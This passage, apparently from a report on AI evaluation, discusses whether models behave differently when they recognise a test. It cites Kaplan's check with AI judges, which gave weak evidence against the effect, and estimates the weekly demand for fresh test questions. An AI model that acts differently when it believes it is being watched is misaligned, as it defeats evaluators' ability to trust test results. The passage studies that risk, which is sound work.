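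A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. Kaplan had two AI judges rate how much each question looked like a test, and the most test-like questions showed no less drift than the others. This is weak evidence against the effect, but Kaplan could not rule it out. Questions from real traffic would be harder to recognise as a test, and they would also supply the fresh data. A developer testing 34 versions a week on 2,000 new questions each would need 68,000 questions a week.
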